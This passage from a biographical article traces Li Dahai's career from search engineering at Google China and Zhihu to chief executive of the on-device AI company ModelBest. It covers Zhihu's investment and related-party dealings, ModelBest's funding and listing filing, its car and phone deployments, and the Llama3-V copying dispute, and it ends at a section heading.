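# Li Dahai: career from search engineer and Zhihu technology chief to head of ModelBest

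## Education, search engineering and the Zhihu years, 2003 to 2023

Li Dahai (李大海) is a Chinese software engineer and executive who heads ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that builds AI models. He previously worked on search engines for more than eight years, then helped run Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site. His background is in engineering and management, and his CV lists no research posts.

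ModelBest makes large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values inside it that training adjusts. ModelBest keeps this number low because it specialises in on-device models, which run on the phone, car or computer itself rather than on a remote server. The company's models already run in car cockpits and flagship phones, according to 智东西's *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026), a news report on a letter Li and his co-founders sent to staff in August 2026.

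### Mathematics and search

Most public information about Li's early career comes from Zhihu's *Global Offering*, the prospectus for the company's Hong Kong share sale in April 2022. Zhihu's *Corporate Information*, a later page for investors, has almost the same biography and adds the dates when he changed posts at Zhihu.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2003 | Bachelor's degree, mathematics and applied mathematics | Beijing University of Chemical Technology |
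| July 2006 | Master's degree, mathematics | Peking University |
| June 2007 to September 2010 | Engineer, search | Google China |
| August 2010 to August 2013 | Engineering director | YunYun |
| August 2013 to December 2015 | Several posts, including head of search technology | Wandoujia |
| December 2015 to April 2018 | Senior vice president | Zhihu |
| May 2018 to June 2024 | Chief technology officer | Zhihu |
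| March 2021 to June 2024 | Executive director (non-executive from June 2024) | Zhihu |

The agreement between the two biographies is weak confirmation because Zhihu published both. Zonebourse's *Dahai Li*, an entry in a financial database, gives the same end years for his three earlier jobs, but such databases often copy company filings. Neither biography lists anything for the eleven months between his master's degree and his job at Google. His job at YunYun begins a month before the one at Google ends, which may reflect a notice period or an imprecise date.

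Li studied mathematics at Peking University, whose reputation in AI now comes mostly from another field, computational linguistics. 甲子光年's *AI浪潮里的北大人* (2026), an article on the university's graduates in the AI industry, traces Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, and Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo, to the university's Institute of Computational Linguistics. Li graduated years before either of them worked there, and the first job on his CV that dealt with text was at Google.

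A web search engine works in stages. First, a crawler downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Then an indexer lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. To answer a two-word query, the engine fetches the lists for both words and keeps the pages that appear in both. That can still leave millions of pages, so the last stage, ranking, scores each one on signals such as where the words appear on the page, how many other pages link to it and what earlier users clicked. Search engineers spend much of their time on ranking. They change a signal or its weight, compare the new order with the old one on a sample of queries, and keep the change if the results improve. Zhihu does not specify which stage Li worked on at Google.

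Google moved its Chinese search service from the mainland to Hong Kong in March 2010, after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and Li left the company about six months later. Neither biography gives his reason. He then joined YunYun, a start-up with its own search engine, where he now managed engineers as engineering director. In 2013 he moved to Wandoujia, which ran an app store. Google's own store does not serve mainland China, so Android users there get their apps from independent stores. Searching an app store is a smaller problem than searching the web, but it is harder in one way because apps do not link to each other, so the ranking has to rely on descriptions, downloads and ratings.

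### Zhihu

Zhihu users post and answer questions, and readers vote the answers up or down. The company dates its launch to 2010, but the Wikipedia article *Zhihu* gives 26 January 2011. Ouyang and Yang (2017), in *Zhihu banks on a knowledge-seeking crowd willing to pay*, recalled that in its first year the site was seen as little more than a copy of Quora, the American question-and-answer site. Zhihu had 17 million registered users in May 2015, seven months before Li arrived, and more than 220 million by the end of 2018. An average of 99.6 million people a month used it on their phones in the last quarter of 2021, a stricter measure than registered users.

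Zhihu credits Li personally only with overseeing "the technology research and development of our Group". In its prospectus, the company always uses "we" when describing the technology itself and does not attribute any particular design to him. The systems described below are therefore the work of departments that Li helped to lead and, from May 2018, headed.

The central system is TopicRank, an algorithm that gives each user a weight in each field, based on the knowledge and experience the user has shown there. It scores an answer from the author's weight and from the votes, which are weighted by voter. The results then feed back into the users' weights. For example, a cardiologist with a long history of well-received answers has more influence than a film critic when voting on an answer about heart disease, but less when voting on one about cinema. Web search engines use a similar loop,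 in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more than one from an obscure page. One obvious worry is that users who gained weight early help decide who gains it next. Zhihu's account of TopicRank includes no test of how well the weights match real expertise.

Several other systems draw on the same data about users:

- Question routing looks for people who have written about a subject or shown interest in it, sends them a new question, and watches whether they respond, which improves the next round of invitations.
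- The recommendation system builds a personal home feed for each user.
- Search combines deep learning (many-layered neural networks) with older models.
- A content filter folds or removes posts that are unfriendly, irrelevant or biased, and a separate system looks for users who cast votes in breach of the rules.

Zhihu says the filter is accurate and reacts in milliseconds, but gives no error rates, so the number of acceptable posts it removed is unknown. Staff also reviewed content, and some users served as "jurors" who decided the facts in disputes.

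The recommendation system also mattered for revenue. Zhihu sold companies a service called content-commerce solutions, which promoted their products through answers, articles and videos that appeared in the same feed as other posts. The service had 80 customers in 2019 and 5,745 in 2021. The 2021 customers paid about RMB170,000 each, for a total of nearly RMB1 billion, a third of the company's revenue. Zhihu said it judged this material by the same standard as ordinary posts.

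The prospectus's chapter on technology does not mention large language models. It describes older kinds of natural language processing, namely software that classifies posts and detects their tone, and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items. Zhihu's public code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, is consistent with this. It includes SERank, a learning-to-rank method. Such methods learn from examples how to order items, whereas engineers once set the weights by hand. The code also includes TLLM_QMM, a tool for running language models whose parameters are stored in fewer bits than usual. This tool is poor evidence that Li worked on language models at Zhihu, because it builds on TensorRT-LLM, which Nvidia released only in late 2023, when he was already chief executive of ModelBest.

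At the end of 2021, research and development was Zhihu's largest department, with 1,141 of its 2,649 employees. Zhihu spent RMB351 million on research and development in 2019, RMB330 million in 2020 and RMB620 million (about US$97 million) in 2021. Revenue grew much faster, from RMB671 million in 2019 to almost RMB3 billion in 2021, so research and development fell from 52% of revenue to 21%. In 2021 Zhihu spent more than two and a half times as much on sales and marketing as on research and development, and lost RMB1.3 billion.

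Li Dahai also shared the direction of this work with at least one other senior engineer. Liao (2017), in *Q&A Platform Zhihu Poaches Baidu Scientist*, reported in December 2017 that Zhihu had hired Li Daren, a different person and a former chief architect at the search company Baidu, as a vice president. Li Daren was to head the technology team and oversee search, recommendation and AI modelling. Li Dahai held the higher title and became chief technology officer five months later, so Li Daren probably reported to him, but the later search and recommendation work should be credited at least partly to Li Daren.

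### Li's own account

Li discussed his work at Zhihu in an interview with Tencent Cloud, the cloud computing business of the internet company Tencent. The interview survives only as a summary in BestHub's *How AI and Cloud Are Redefining Knowledge Sharing*, so the wording may not be his. The summary is undated but gives his title as senior vice president, so the interview probably took place between December 2015 and April 2018. It lists his earlier employers as Google, Wandoujia and "CloudRang", apparently a garbled version of YunYun (*yun* is Chinese for "cloud").

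Most of the interview concerned question routing. Li described a network in which every user can be an expert on something, and an algorithm that analyzes a question's meaning and finds users with authority on the subject. After Zhihu automated its invitations to answer, the number of answers rose by 300%, which taken literally means it quadrupled. BestHub gives no baseline or period for the figure, and Zhihu's registered users multiplied about thirteenfold between May 2015 and the end of 2018, so some of the rise would probably have happened without automation.

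Li also considered the community's standards more important than the software's performance, especially for controversial or low-quality posts. He wanted the algorithms to reflect Zhihu's stated values of seriousness, professionalism and friendliness. This is consistent with the use of human jurors, and it is the closest thing to a personal view of the work from these years.

He also praised Tencent Cloud. Zhihu had moved its systems there in about six months, and he said the move had lowered costs and made server use more flexible. The interviewer had an interest in a favorable answer, because Tencent was selling Zhihu the service and in 2022 owned almost 13% of Zhihu's Class A shares.

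BestHub also calls Li a "partner" in Zhihu, a title that neither of the company's biographies uses. Zhihu is a Cayman Islands company with shareholders, so "partner" is probably a courtesy title for a senior executive and weak evidence of what he owned or controlled.

### The two listings

Zhihu went public in New York in 2021. Li joined its board as an executive director on 25 March that year, the same day as the chief financial officer, Sun Wei, and two independent directors. When Zhihu prepared to list in Hong Kong a year later, he was one of three executive directors on a board of eight. The others were Sun and the founder, Zhou Yuan, who was chairman and chief executive and would hold about 43% of the votes on most matters after the listing.

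Zhihu's New York offering brought in most of the RMB4.9 billion the company raised from financing in 2021. Zhihu received nothing from the Hong Kong offering, in which existing shareholders offered 26 million shares at up to HK$51.80 each. Holdings before and after the sale show that four groups of investors (Capital Today, Innovation Works, Qiming and SAIF) sold all 26 million, so Li sold none.

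Li's documented role in the listings was as a director. The board stated in the Hong Kong prospectus that Zhihu had enough working capital for at least the next twelve months, and Li shared responsibility for that opinion. Zhihu put Sun in charge of investment and financing, while Li remained in charge of technology.

Li was still Zhihu's technology chief when he joined ModelBest's board in March 2023, the year Zhihu invested in the company. He did not step down from the Zhihu post until June 2024, Dou (2024) reported in *Model Best's CEO Quits as Tech Chief at Quora-Like Zhihu*.

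## Zhihu's investment in ModelBest and Li's move there, 2023 to 2024

ModelBest was seven months old when Li joined its board, but the people behind it had been training language models since 2020. It came out of Tsinghua University's natural language processing laboratory in Beijing. Liu Zhiyuan, a professor of computer science at Tsinghua, is its chief scientist, according to 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026). Zeng Guoyang, Liu's former student at the laboratory, is a co-founder.

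### ModelBest before Li

Most of the early history comes from Zeng's recollections in Beijing Youth Daily's *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”* (2026), so it is largely the company's own version. Zeng taught himself to program at eight, won a place at Tsinghua with a gold medal in an informatics competition, and joined the laboratory in his second year. In 2020, with support from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, he led a team that trained a large Chinese-language model. The newspaper calls it the first in China, though that depends on what counts as large.

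The team had to build almost everything itself, including its training data, because no large collection of Chinese text existed for training. It also found no computer room in China that could handle the job, so it worked with Tsinghua's high-performance computing group to install, connect and tune the machines. The team later released the results for others to use.

This habit of publishing led the founders to start OpenBMB, an open-source community, before they had a company. They wanted to make models with more than ten billion parameters cheaper and easier to train, adapt and run. OpenBMB also helped ModelBest recruit, because researchers who knew the tools later joined the company.

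The first outside money was RMB6 million, which Beijing Youth Daily describes as friendly sponsorship. The founders registered ModelBest in August 2022 and rented a little over 100 square metres in a neighbouring office building. Early in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous, the entrepreneur Wang Xiaochuan visited and asked whether their model could write a four-turn conversation between a doctor and a patient. Zeng said he could only try, but the model wrote one, and he recalls that everyone in the room, including the team, was astonished.

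ModelBest therefore had a working model, but Zeng also says that its large models, which ran on remote servers, were expensive and had no clear way to make money.

### From board seat to chief executive

Li became a director of ModelBest in March 2023 and its chief executive in June, according to his biography in Zhihu's *Annual Report 2023*. News of Zhihu's investment came in April. 杨 (2026) reported in *面壁智能启动IPO* that Zhihu led this angel (early-stage) round and that the model developer Zhipu AI also took part. Li probably joined the board as Zhihu's representative, since investors often take a seat as part of a deal and Zhihu calls ModelBest "a portfolio investee" in his biography.

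The public explanations concern the partnership more than the choice of Li. In April 2024 the share-trading platform Moomoo carried an account that described Zhihu as a strategic partner in building ModelBest's team as well as its models. Zhihu's founder, Zhou Yuan, said in the account that working with ModelBest would shorten the time needed to develop model technology and help both development and practical use. He also said AI extends human abilities, and he hoped models would make Zhihu more convenient and useful.

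The most likely reason ModelBest's founders wanted a chief executive from outside the laboratory is that they were researchers with an expensive product and few ideas about how to sell it, while Li had run a large engineering department at a listed company. 智东西 credits him with long experience of products and commercialisation as well as technology. His appointment also put a manager Zhihu knew in charge of the company it had invested in.

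### In what sense Li is a co-founder

The dates show that Li did not co-found ModelBest, although 智东西 calls both him and Liu co-founders. Beijing Youth Daily says that Zeng founded the company with Liu in 2022 and does not mention Li. The earliest link to ModelBest in Zhihu's biographies of Li is his board seat of March 2023. Those biographies call him a director and chief executive of ModelBest but never a founder, although they call Zhou the founder of Zhihu.

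The title of co-founder makes more sense as a description of Li's rank and ownership than of a role in starting ModelBest. When the company began preparing for a stock-market listing in August 2026, Li held 5.92% of it and Liu, the chief scientist, held 6.79%, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). Li's stake is closer to a founder's share than to an ordinary manager's. Start-ups also often give the co-founder title to senior people who arrive in the first year. Li did not take part in the research that produced the company, and there is no sign that he helped to set it up.

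### Zhihaitu AI and what each company gained

Zhihu had tens of millions of users who came to it with questions, and an archive of Chinese text that held 774.7 million pieces of content by the end of 2023. ModelBest had people who could train models, and its founders already knew how hard Chinese text was to find. In April 2023, the same month the investment was reported, the companies launched their first joint product, a large language model called Zhihaitu AI (知海图AI).

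Zhihaitu launched so soon after the announcement that the companies must have started work on it beforehand. Training a large model from scratch usually takes months, so they probably adapted one that ModelBest already had. Zhihu registered Zhihaitu with the Chinese authorities in November 2023, and by the time of its annual report for that year it put the model's size at 100 billion parameters. That is much larger than the small on-device models for which ModelBest is now known.

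In March 2024 Zhihu used Zhihaitu for an AI search feature that answered questions directly and let users ask follow-up questions. Such a feature usually works in two steps:

1. The software looks for posts that match the question, much as an ordinary search engine does.
2. It passes the best matches to a language model, which writes one answer from them.

For example, someone who asks whether to repair an old car could get one summary of what several mechanics wrote on Zhihu, then ask about a particular fault. The model can learn from Zhihu's archive during training and draw on it again when it answers. The first step is also close to the search work Li had done since 2007.

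It is less clear how much of Zhihaitu was ModelBest's work. Moomoo says the two companies developed it jointly, whereas Zhihu lists it among the achievements of its "internal initiatives" and does not mention ModelBest in that passage. Each account suits its purpose, since Moomoo's announced a funding round for ModelBest and Zhihu's was addressed to its shareholders. Joint development is more plausible, because Zhihu had little record of training large models before 2023. From June of that year Li ran ModelBest while also heading technology at Zhihu, so there was little distinction between internal and joint work anyway.

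In June 2024 Zhihu officially introduced the search feature as Zhihu Zhida (知乎直答), and in October it added a search of more than 50 million academic articles. The review of AI work in Zhihu's *Annual Report 2024* covers Zhida at length but names neither Zhihaitu nor ModelBest, so Zhihu may have moved to other models by then. ModelBest's lasting gains from Zhihu were money, a first large user and a chief executive. It is unclear whether ModelBest could also use Zhihu's text in models for other customers.

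### The money between the two companies

Zhihu's annual reports list ModelBest as a related party, meaning that ties between the two companies might affect their dealings with each other. The notes give amounts but no percentage stake. The table shows these amounts alongside the total value of Zhihu's shares in companies that have no ready market price. The last column uses figures from Zhihu's *Annual Report 2025*.

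| RMB million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services Zhihu provided to ModelBest during the year | 0.5 | 2.7 | None listed |
| Owed to Zhihu by ModelBest at year-end | 13.6 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Investment money Zhihu still owed ModelBest at year-end | 14.6 | 0 | None listed |
| All Zhihu's shares without a ready market price, at year-end | 44.6 | 51.2 | 141.0 |

By the end of 2023, Zhihu had paid or promised ModelBest roughly RMB14.6 million to RMB44.6 million (about US$2 million to US$6 million), if its ModelBest shares were recorded among its holdings without a market price. The lower figure is the amount Zhihu still owed ModelBest. The upper figure is the total value of those holdings, which had been zero a year earlier. The shares may have been recorded elsewhere, because accountants use a different method when an investor has significant influence over a company, and Zhihu's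 executives sat on ModelBest's board.

Zhihu also invested in ModelBest's next round, which raised hundreds of millions of yuan in April 2024. Zhihu's holdings in this group rose by only RMB6.6 million that year, so on the same assumption, its share of the round was small unless it sold other holdings in the group.

The investment probably rose in value on paper. Under American accounting rules, most such holdings stay near their cost until a new transaction sets a price, whereas international rules require them to be revalued each year. Zhihu's comparison of the two methods shows that the international rules would have added gains of RMB58.0 million in 2023 and RMB68.5 million in 2024. The gains are for all such holdings, and Zhihu does not give a separate figure for ModelBest.

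By August 2026 the largest shareholder in ModelBest was a partnership called Beijing Qingyu Qihang, with 16.45%. Liu and Li were the third and fourth largest. If Zhihu still held its shares through a single entity, that entity must have been the second-largest shareholder or held less than Li.

ModelBest mainly owed Zhihu for costs that Zhihu had paid on its behalf. Zhihu does not specify these costs in the notes. The arrangement was in effect credit for a young company, and the debt grew by RMB10 million in 2024 even though ModelBest had just raised far more than that. No debt remained by the end of 2025. Zhihu lists no significant purchases of services from ModelBest in any of the three years, so it either got ModelBest's help with models without a separate fee or paid too little to report.

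The missing entry for services in 2025 is poor evidence that trade stopped. In the same table, Zhihu also leaves out the RMB2.7 million it had reported for 2024, which suggests that it had stopped listing small amounts.

### The year of two posts

From June 2023 to June 2024, Li was both chief executive of ModelBest and chief technology officer of Zhihu. Both jobs were demanding at the time. Zhihu was adding AI to its search, and it spent RMB901 million on research and development in 2023, up from RMB763 million in 2022. ModelBest began shifting from large models on remote servers to on-device models in the second half of 2023, within months of Li's appointment. Zeng describes the shift as the team's decision and does not say how much Li contributed to it.

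Li's salary and benefits at Zhihu rose from RMB1.80 million in 2022 to RMB1.95 million in 2023 despite his second job at ModelBest, and his bonus also rose. His total pay fell from RMB13.3 million to RMB6.9 million, but only because the recorded cost of his share awards was lower. These figures exclude anything ModelBest paid him.

As of April 2024, Li also held 0.059% of the company that operates Zhihu's website, and Zhou held almost all the rest, according to Zhihu's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2024). Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet content businesses, so Zhihu, a Cayman Islands company, controls the operator through contracts while Chinese shareholders own its shares. The contracts pass the operator's profits to Zhihu, so Li's stake mattered mainly as a sign of trust.

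Li had a conflict of interest because he had duties to both companies while they dealt with each other. A generous deal on data, costs or models could help one and hurt the other. Zhou joined ModelBest's board in January 2024, and a month later Zhihu's third executive director resigned. From then until June, every executive director of Zhihu also sat on ModelBest's board, which left only the non-executive and independent directors to judge these dealings from outside.

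Zhihu's 2023 report disclosed Li's posts in his biography and the payments more than a hundred pages later, in the notes to the accounts, without connecting the two. The biography calls the company ModelBest, while the notes call it "Mianbi", from its Chinese name, and describe it only as an investee. A reader who did not know that these were the same company could easily miss that Zhihu was paying the bills of a firm run by its own technology chief.

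In all three reports, Zhihu also states that no director had an interest in a business that competed or was likely to compete with its own. This is defensible, since Zhihu earned its revenue from memberships, advertising and training courses, while ModelBest developed models. It is harder to defend given that Zhihu described Zhihaitu as its own large language model. Competition was probably a smaller problem than the dealings between the companies, which were a more direct source of conflict. The sums were minor for Zhihu, however, whose revenue in 2023 was RMB4.2 billion.

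Li resigned as Zhihu's technology chief on 5 June 2024, ending his double role. Dou reported that, according to Zhihu, he was leaving to devote himself to ModelBest. Sun Bin, a former vice president of the video site iQiyi, replaced him the same day. That week, a dispute over a Stanford team's copying of a ModelBest model was in the news.

Li stayed on Zhihu's board as a non-executive director, a member who does not help run the company day to day. He still held that seat in April 2026, and Zhihu paid him nothing for it in 2025. Zhou's biography in the report for 2025 no longer mentions a seat on ModelBest's board, so he seems to have since left it. But Zhihu can be slow to correct these biographies. In April 2025, ten months after Li resigned, it still wrote that he "oversees" its technology.

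## Li as head of ModelBest, 2024 to 2026

Li is chairman and chief executive of ModelBest and a non-executive director of Zhihu. 智东西 reported both ModelBest titles in August 2026, and Zhihu listed him as a director in its *Annual Report 2025*, published in April 2026. There is no sign that either role has changed since. The Zhihu seat takes little of his time, since the board met four times in 2025 and he sat on none of its committees. He attended every board meeting that year.

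The date Li became ModelBest's chairman is less clear. 李明明 (2026), in *200亿估值清华系独角兽加入AI上市潮 面壁智能启动IPO*, implies that he became both chairman and chief executive when he joined, but Zhihu's biographies list him only as a director and chief executive.

### Who does what

李明明 describes Li and Liu Zhiyuan as the company's two engines, with Li responsible for engineering and Liu for research. Liu also has his university work, so Li probably handles most of the company's daily management.

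Lei Shengtao, the chief operating officer, seems to handle products and customers. At the Beijing motor show in April 2026, Li explained why ModelBest makes on-device models, while Lei presented the car product, answered customers' usual objections and discussed exports (李文瑶, 2026, *2026北京国际车展|“领先海外两年”,中国端侧大模型能否靠汽车出海“反向输出”?*). Zeng Guoyang, who led the early training work, explains the technology to the press. This division is partly a guess based on who speaks about what, and the roles probably overlap.

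### Who pays for a small model

ModelBest gives away MiniCPM, its series of small models, so downloads bring in no money by themselves. Its main commercial customers are manufacturers that want a model fitted to their own products. This takes a lot of engineering, because the model has to fit into the device's memory, run fast enough on its chip and not use too much power. In their August letter, Li and his co-founders called this drudgery a moat that competitors would find hard to cross.

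On-device models can also save manufacturers money, because they run on hardware the user has already bought, while a cloud model costs its operator money for each request. The saving matters most for small, frequent requests, such as voice commands.

Li told 黄 (2026), in *WAIC大咖说*, that before ModelBest takes on a partner or a line of business, it asks whether the need for an on-device model is real, whether the work can be repeated at scale, and whether it can make a profit. He added that the business works only if the end user is willing to pay for the extra intelligence. The amount manufacturers pay ModelBest per car or phone is not public.

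The company also sells some hardware itself. In March 2026 it launched EdgeClaw Box, a ready-to-use device that runs AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The device is aimed at one-person companies and businesses with sensitive data.

### Why cars came first

Cars need on-device models more than most products do. Many new cars have few physical buttons, so drivers control the windows and air conditioning through software. If that software depends on a remote server, these controls may fail in a tunnel or an underground car park. Zeng told Beijing Youth Daily that drivers also will not wait five seconds for a window to open. Privacy is another reason, since cabin cameras and microphones record the people inside.

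Cars are also easier to supply than phones. Li said phones have less battery power and stricter heat limits, and that ModelBest was still working to get good performance within those limits.

The first two cars with ModelBest's system arrived in late 2025:

- Geely's Galaxy M9 went on sale in September. Its model turns camera images and language into actions, and it controls the fog lights, adjusts the windows and watches for danger to children.
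- Changan Mazda's EZ-60 reached mass production in October. Its model can operate the on-screen menus for the driver.

By April 2026 SAIC Volkswagen and GAC had also chosen ModelBest as a supplier. In August 智东西 reported a forecast that several hundred thousand cars would carry ModelBest's models in 2026.

In cars, ModelBest's on-device model handles the cabin, private data and the vehicle's controls, while a cloud model looks up restaurants, weather and traffic. A feature for accidents, due in production cars by the end of 2026, uses both kinds of model. After a collision, the on-device model checks the vehicle's systems and camera images, and within about a minute gives the driver instructions on what to do and which photographs to take. It also sends its findings to the driver's phone, where a larger cloud model estimates who was at fault and what repairs might cost.

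Lei said customers want a model that is good, fast and cheap, which is hard to achieve all at once. Some ask why a large model needs 0.8 seconds to recognise something that an older, simpler neural network recognised in 0.5. He answers that a well-trained small model can come close to a cloud model's quality with much less delay. ModelBest also adapts its models to chips from many makers, including Qualcomm, Intel, MediaTek and Nvidia. It worked with Intel to develop a separate computing box that gives a car enough processing power to run the models.

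Zeng says ModelBest has no direct competitor in on-device models for cars in China, because larger rivals such as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao mainly promote cloud systems. That is the company's own view of a narrow market, and Alibaba and ByteDance both have the money to enter it.

### Samsung and the July 2026 register

On 15 July 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published its first list of registered AI services that run on phones. The seven entries were from Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi, Samsung, OPPO, vivo and Nubia. ModelBest supplies MiniCPM as the on-device model behind Samsung's entry, Galaxy AI, but has no entry of its own. Apple chose Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu as its suppliers.

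中国基金报 calls ModelBest the only large-model company that took part in the registration with an on-device model. That claim depends on how one counts Alibaba and ByteDance, whose Doubao model is in the Nubia entry.

*面壁智能启动IPO辅导* (郑, 2026) describes the arrangement as MiniCPM's entry into the supply chain for Samsung's flagship phones. The fee and the number of phones are not public. Samsung has had a very small share of the Chinese phone market for years, so if the deal covers only China, it probably helps ModelBest more as a reference for other customers than as a source of income.

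The larger risk is that phone makers will build their own models. Xiaomi, for example, increased its investment in its MiMo models in 2026. Li expects most phone makers to buy from outside suppliers eventually, but he accepts that some still prefer their own.

In May 2026 ModelBest released MiniCPM-V 4.6, a model for images and text with 1.3 billion parameters that runs in about 6 gigabytes of memory. Memory was becoming much more expensive at the time, which may help ModelBest because it made small models more attractive to manufacturers of cheaper devices.

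### Funding from 2024 to 2026

After Zhihu's angel investment, ModelBest raised money at least seven times between April 2024 and July 2026. The table combines DoNews's *面壁智能*, a running list of news about the company, with 财新's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026) and funding notices in Securities Times.

| Announced or reported | Amount | Investors named for the round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Hundreds of millions of yuan | Zhihu, among others |
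| December 2024 | Hundreds of millions of yuan | Several joint leaders, not named |
| May 2025 | Hundreds of millions of yuan | Not named |
| December 2025 | Hundreds of millions of yuan | Not named |
| February 2026 | Hundreds of millions of yuan | China Telecom (leader), CITIC Goldstone and another CITIC fund |
| April 2026 | Hundreds of millions of yuan | Shenzhen Capital Group and the investment arm of Inovance, an industrial automation company (joint leaders) |
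| July 2026 | Not given | State-backed funds, including China Internet Investment Fund |

Yang counts three funding rounds in 2025, so one was probably not announced separately. Other investors have included Huawei's investment company Hubble and a Beijing city fund for the AI industry.

Some of the investors are useful to ModelBest beyond their funding. China Telecom can offer computing power and a network, and Inovance hopes to use ModelBest's models in its automation and robotics products. The July investors included carmakers, which may also be customers.

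ModelBest raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, at a valuation above 20 billion yuan. *Edge AI becomes China's next battleground as ModelBest tops US$2.8 billion valuation* (Yu, 2026) gives the valuation in dollars. The February and April rounds were each described as 数亿 (several hundred million) yuan, which means less than 1 billion. At least 3 billion yuan must therefore have come from the round announced in July or from unannounced investments.

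If all the money bought new shares, the investors from those six months own roughly a quarter of the company or more. Their purchases would have reduced everyone else's percentage stakes, including Li's and Liu's.

### The listing filing

ModelBest became a joint-stock company on 5 August 2026, as Chinese companies must before selling shares to the public. It then registered for listing guidance, the supervised preparation for a share sale, with CITIC Securities as its sponsor. CITIC Securities also has an indirect financial interest in ModelBest through its subsidiary CITIC Goldstone, which invested in February.

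ModelBest most likely filed with the Beijing office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission on 11 August. Securities Times and Yicai's *面壁智能启动IPO* (2026) both took these details from the regulator's website. Beijing also fits the regulator's rules, under which the office where a company is based supervises its guidance, because ModelBest is registered in Beijing's Haidian district. Other outlets gave the date as 12 August, with 智东西 naming the Shanghai office and 杨 the Beijing office.

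During guidance, the sponsor helps the company bring its management structure, accounting and internal controls up to the standard of a listed company. The regulator's local office then checks this work but does not judge whether the company qualifies for a listing, according to the regulator's *首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定*. ModelBest's registration is therefore only a first step, and the exchange has yet to review an application.

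Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026) notes that ModelBest did not specify an exchange board in its filing. The likely choice is Shanghai's STAR Market, which is for technology companies. On 17 June 2026 the Shanghai exchange opened one of its routes for unprofitable companies to AI model developers without large revenue. An applicant must have at least one large model already on the market and in use at scale. ModelBest's obvious evidence for this would be the use of its models in cars. Caixin Global's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) suggests the company could be the first model developer to take this route.

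A person close to the company told Caixin that ModelBest planned to list before the end of 2026 and that the price of its share options had doubled. No further step had become public by early December. A listing by the end of the year looks very unlikely, because the exchange must still review an application and the national regulator must register the share sale.

ModelBest's revenue and losses are not public either. It is expected to use a route for unprofitable companies, which suggests that it is losing money. A prospectus would normally include three years of accounts, which would be the first good evidence of whether Li has built a business as well as raised money.

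### How much control Li has

ModelBest has no controlling shareholder. Its largest shareholder, the partnership Beijing Qingyu Qihang, holds 16.45%. The second-largest, unnamed in news reports, must hold between that and Liu's 6.79%. At a valuation of 20 billion yuan, Li's 5.92% is worth about 1.2 billion yuan.

Li cannot decide a shareholder vote with these shares. Under Chinese company law, an ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes at the meeting, and a major change such as a merger needs two thirds. Li and Liu together have 12.7%. Even with Qingyu Qihang's votes, they would have 29.2%, less than the third needed to be certain of blocking a major change.

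Li's influence could be larger than his stake. The managing partner of a limited partnership usually decides how it votes, and it is unclear who fills that role at Qingyu Qihang. Shareholders can also agree to vote together. Without such an arrangement, Li's power comes mainly from his posts as chairman and chief executive, which he can keep only with the support of other directors and shareholders. Zhou Yuan's large block of votes makes him much more secure at Zhihu. A share sale would probably reduce Li's percentage further, because ModelBest would issue new shares.

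### The staff letter of August 2026

On 26 August 2026, Li, Liu and the other co-founders sent staff a letter for ModelBest's fourth anniversary. They wrote that the company had shown its approach could work and now had to expand it. They wanted it to provide the infrastructure for AI in many industries and devices rather than become "China's OpenAI or Anthropic". 智东西 published the full text, which mentions neither the listing nor any financial results.

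The letter sets three priorities:

1. Improve on-device models, guided by the density law, the company's claim that models need ever fewer parameters for the same ability. The founders want models that take in sound and images continuously, cost less to run and can act on their own. They also want to explore using AI to build AI, as a way to make better models more cheaply.
2. Turn successful projects into products that ModelBest can sell widely, in areas such as consumer electronics, manufacturing, education and law. It would supply models and agents, and work with partners that know each industry.
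3. Treat the company itself as its most important product, by using AI in its internal cooperation, research and decisions.

The founders also wrote that MiniCPM had passed 50 million downloads. The total was 24 million in February 2026, and on 12 August 智东西 reported 38 million and 中国基金报 43 million. The lower August figure was probably out of date. Even the higher one implies 7 million downloads in two weeks, after 19 million in the previous five and a half months, so the totals may not all cover the same things. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer or automated system can download a model many times.

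There has been some progress on using AI to build AI. *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* (胡说成理, 2026), a contributor's column published in November, described ForgeKernel, a ModelBest agent that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Without human help or access to the original code, the agent wrote a version of a core kernel from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that ran 9.8% faster than the original. Kernels suit this kind of automation because a computer can check that the result is correct and measure its speed. Faster kernels can lower the cost of training and running models, but they are only one part of building them.

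## Li's public statements and forecasts

### The Llama3-V dispute

Li first drew wide attention outside China through a dispute over copying. In late May 2024, a team of Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, other developers noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of ModelBest's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, with some names changed.

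The strongest evidence came from ancient bamboo strips held at Tsinghua. ModelBest had taught its model to read the characters on them, using unreleased images that its team had labelled. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made the same mistakes. Separately trained models seldom make the same mistakes, though they often agree on right answers. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, later used this principle in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) as part of a general test for whether two models are related.

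Two of the students apologised on X on 4 June, the day before Li left his post at Zhihu. Dou reported that Li deeply regretted the plagiarism and called for an open, cooperative and trusting community. Li added that the episode showed that teams abroad recognised MiniCPM's quality, though in an unexpected way. According to a DoNews headline that day, Li also thought such copying was hard to avoid.

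This response was mild, but it suited his business. ModelBest had released the model for others to build on, and the students' main offence was presenting it as their own work. The dispute also gave a little-known company a lot of free publicity.

### The density law

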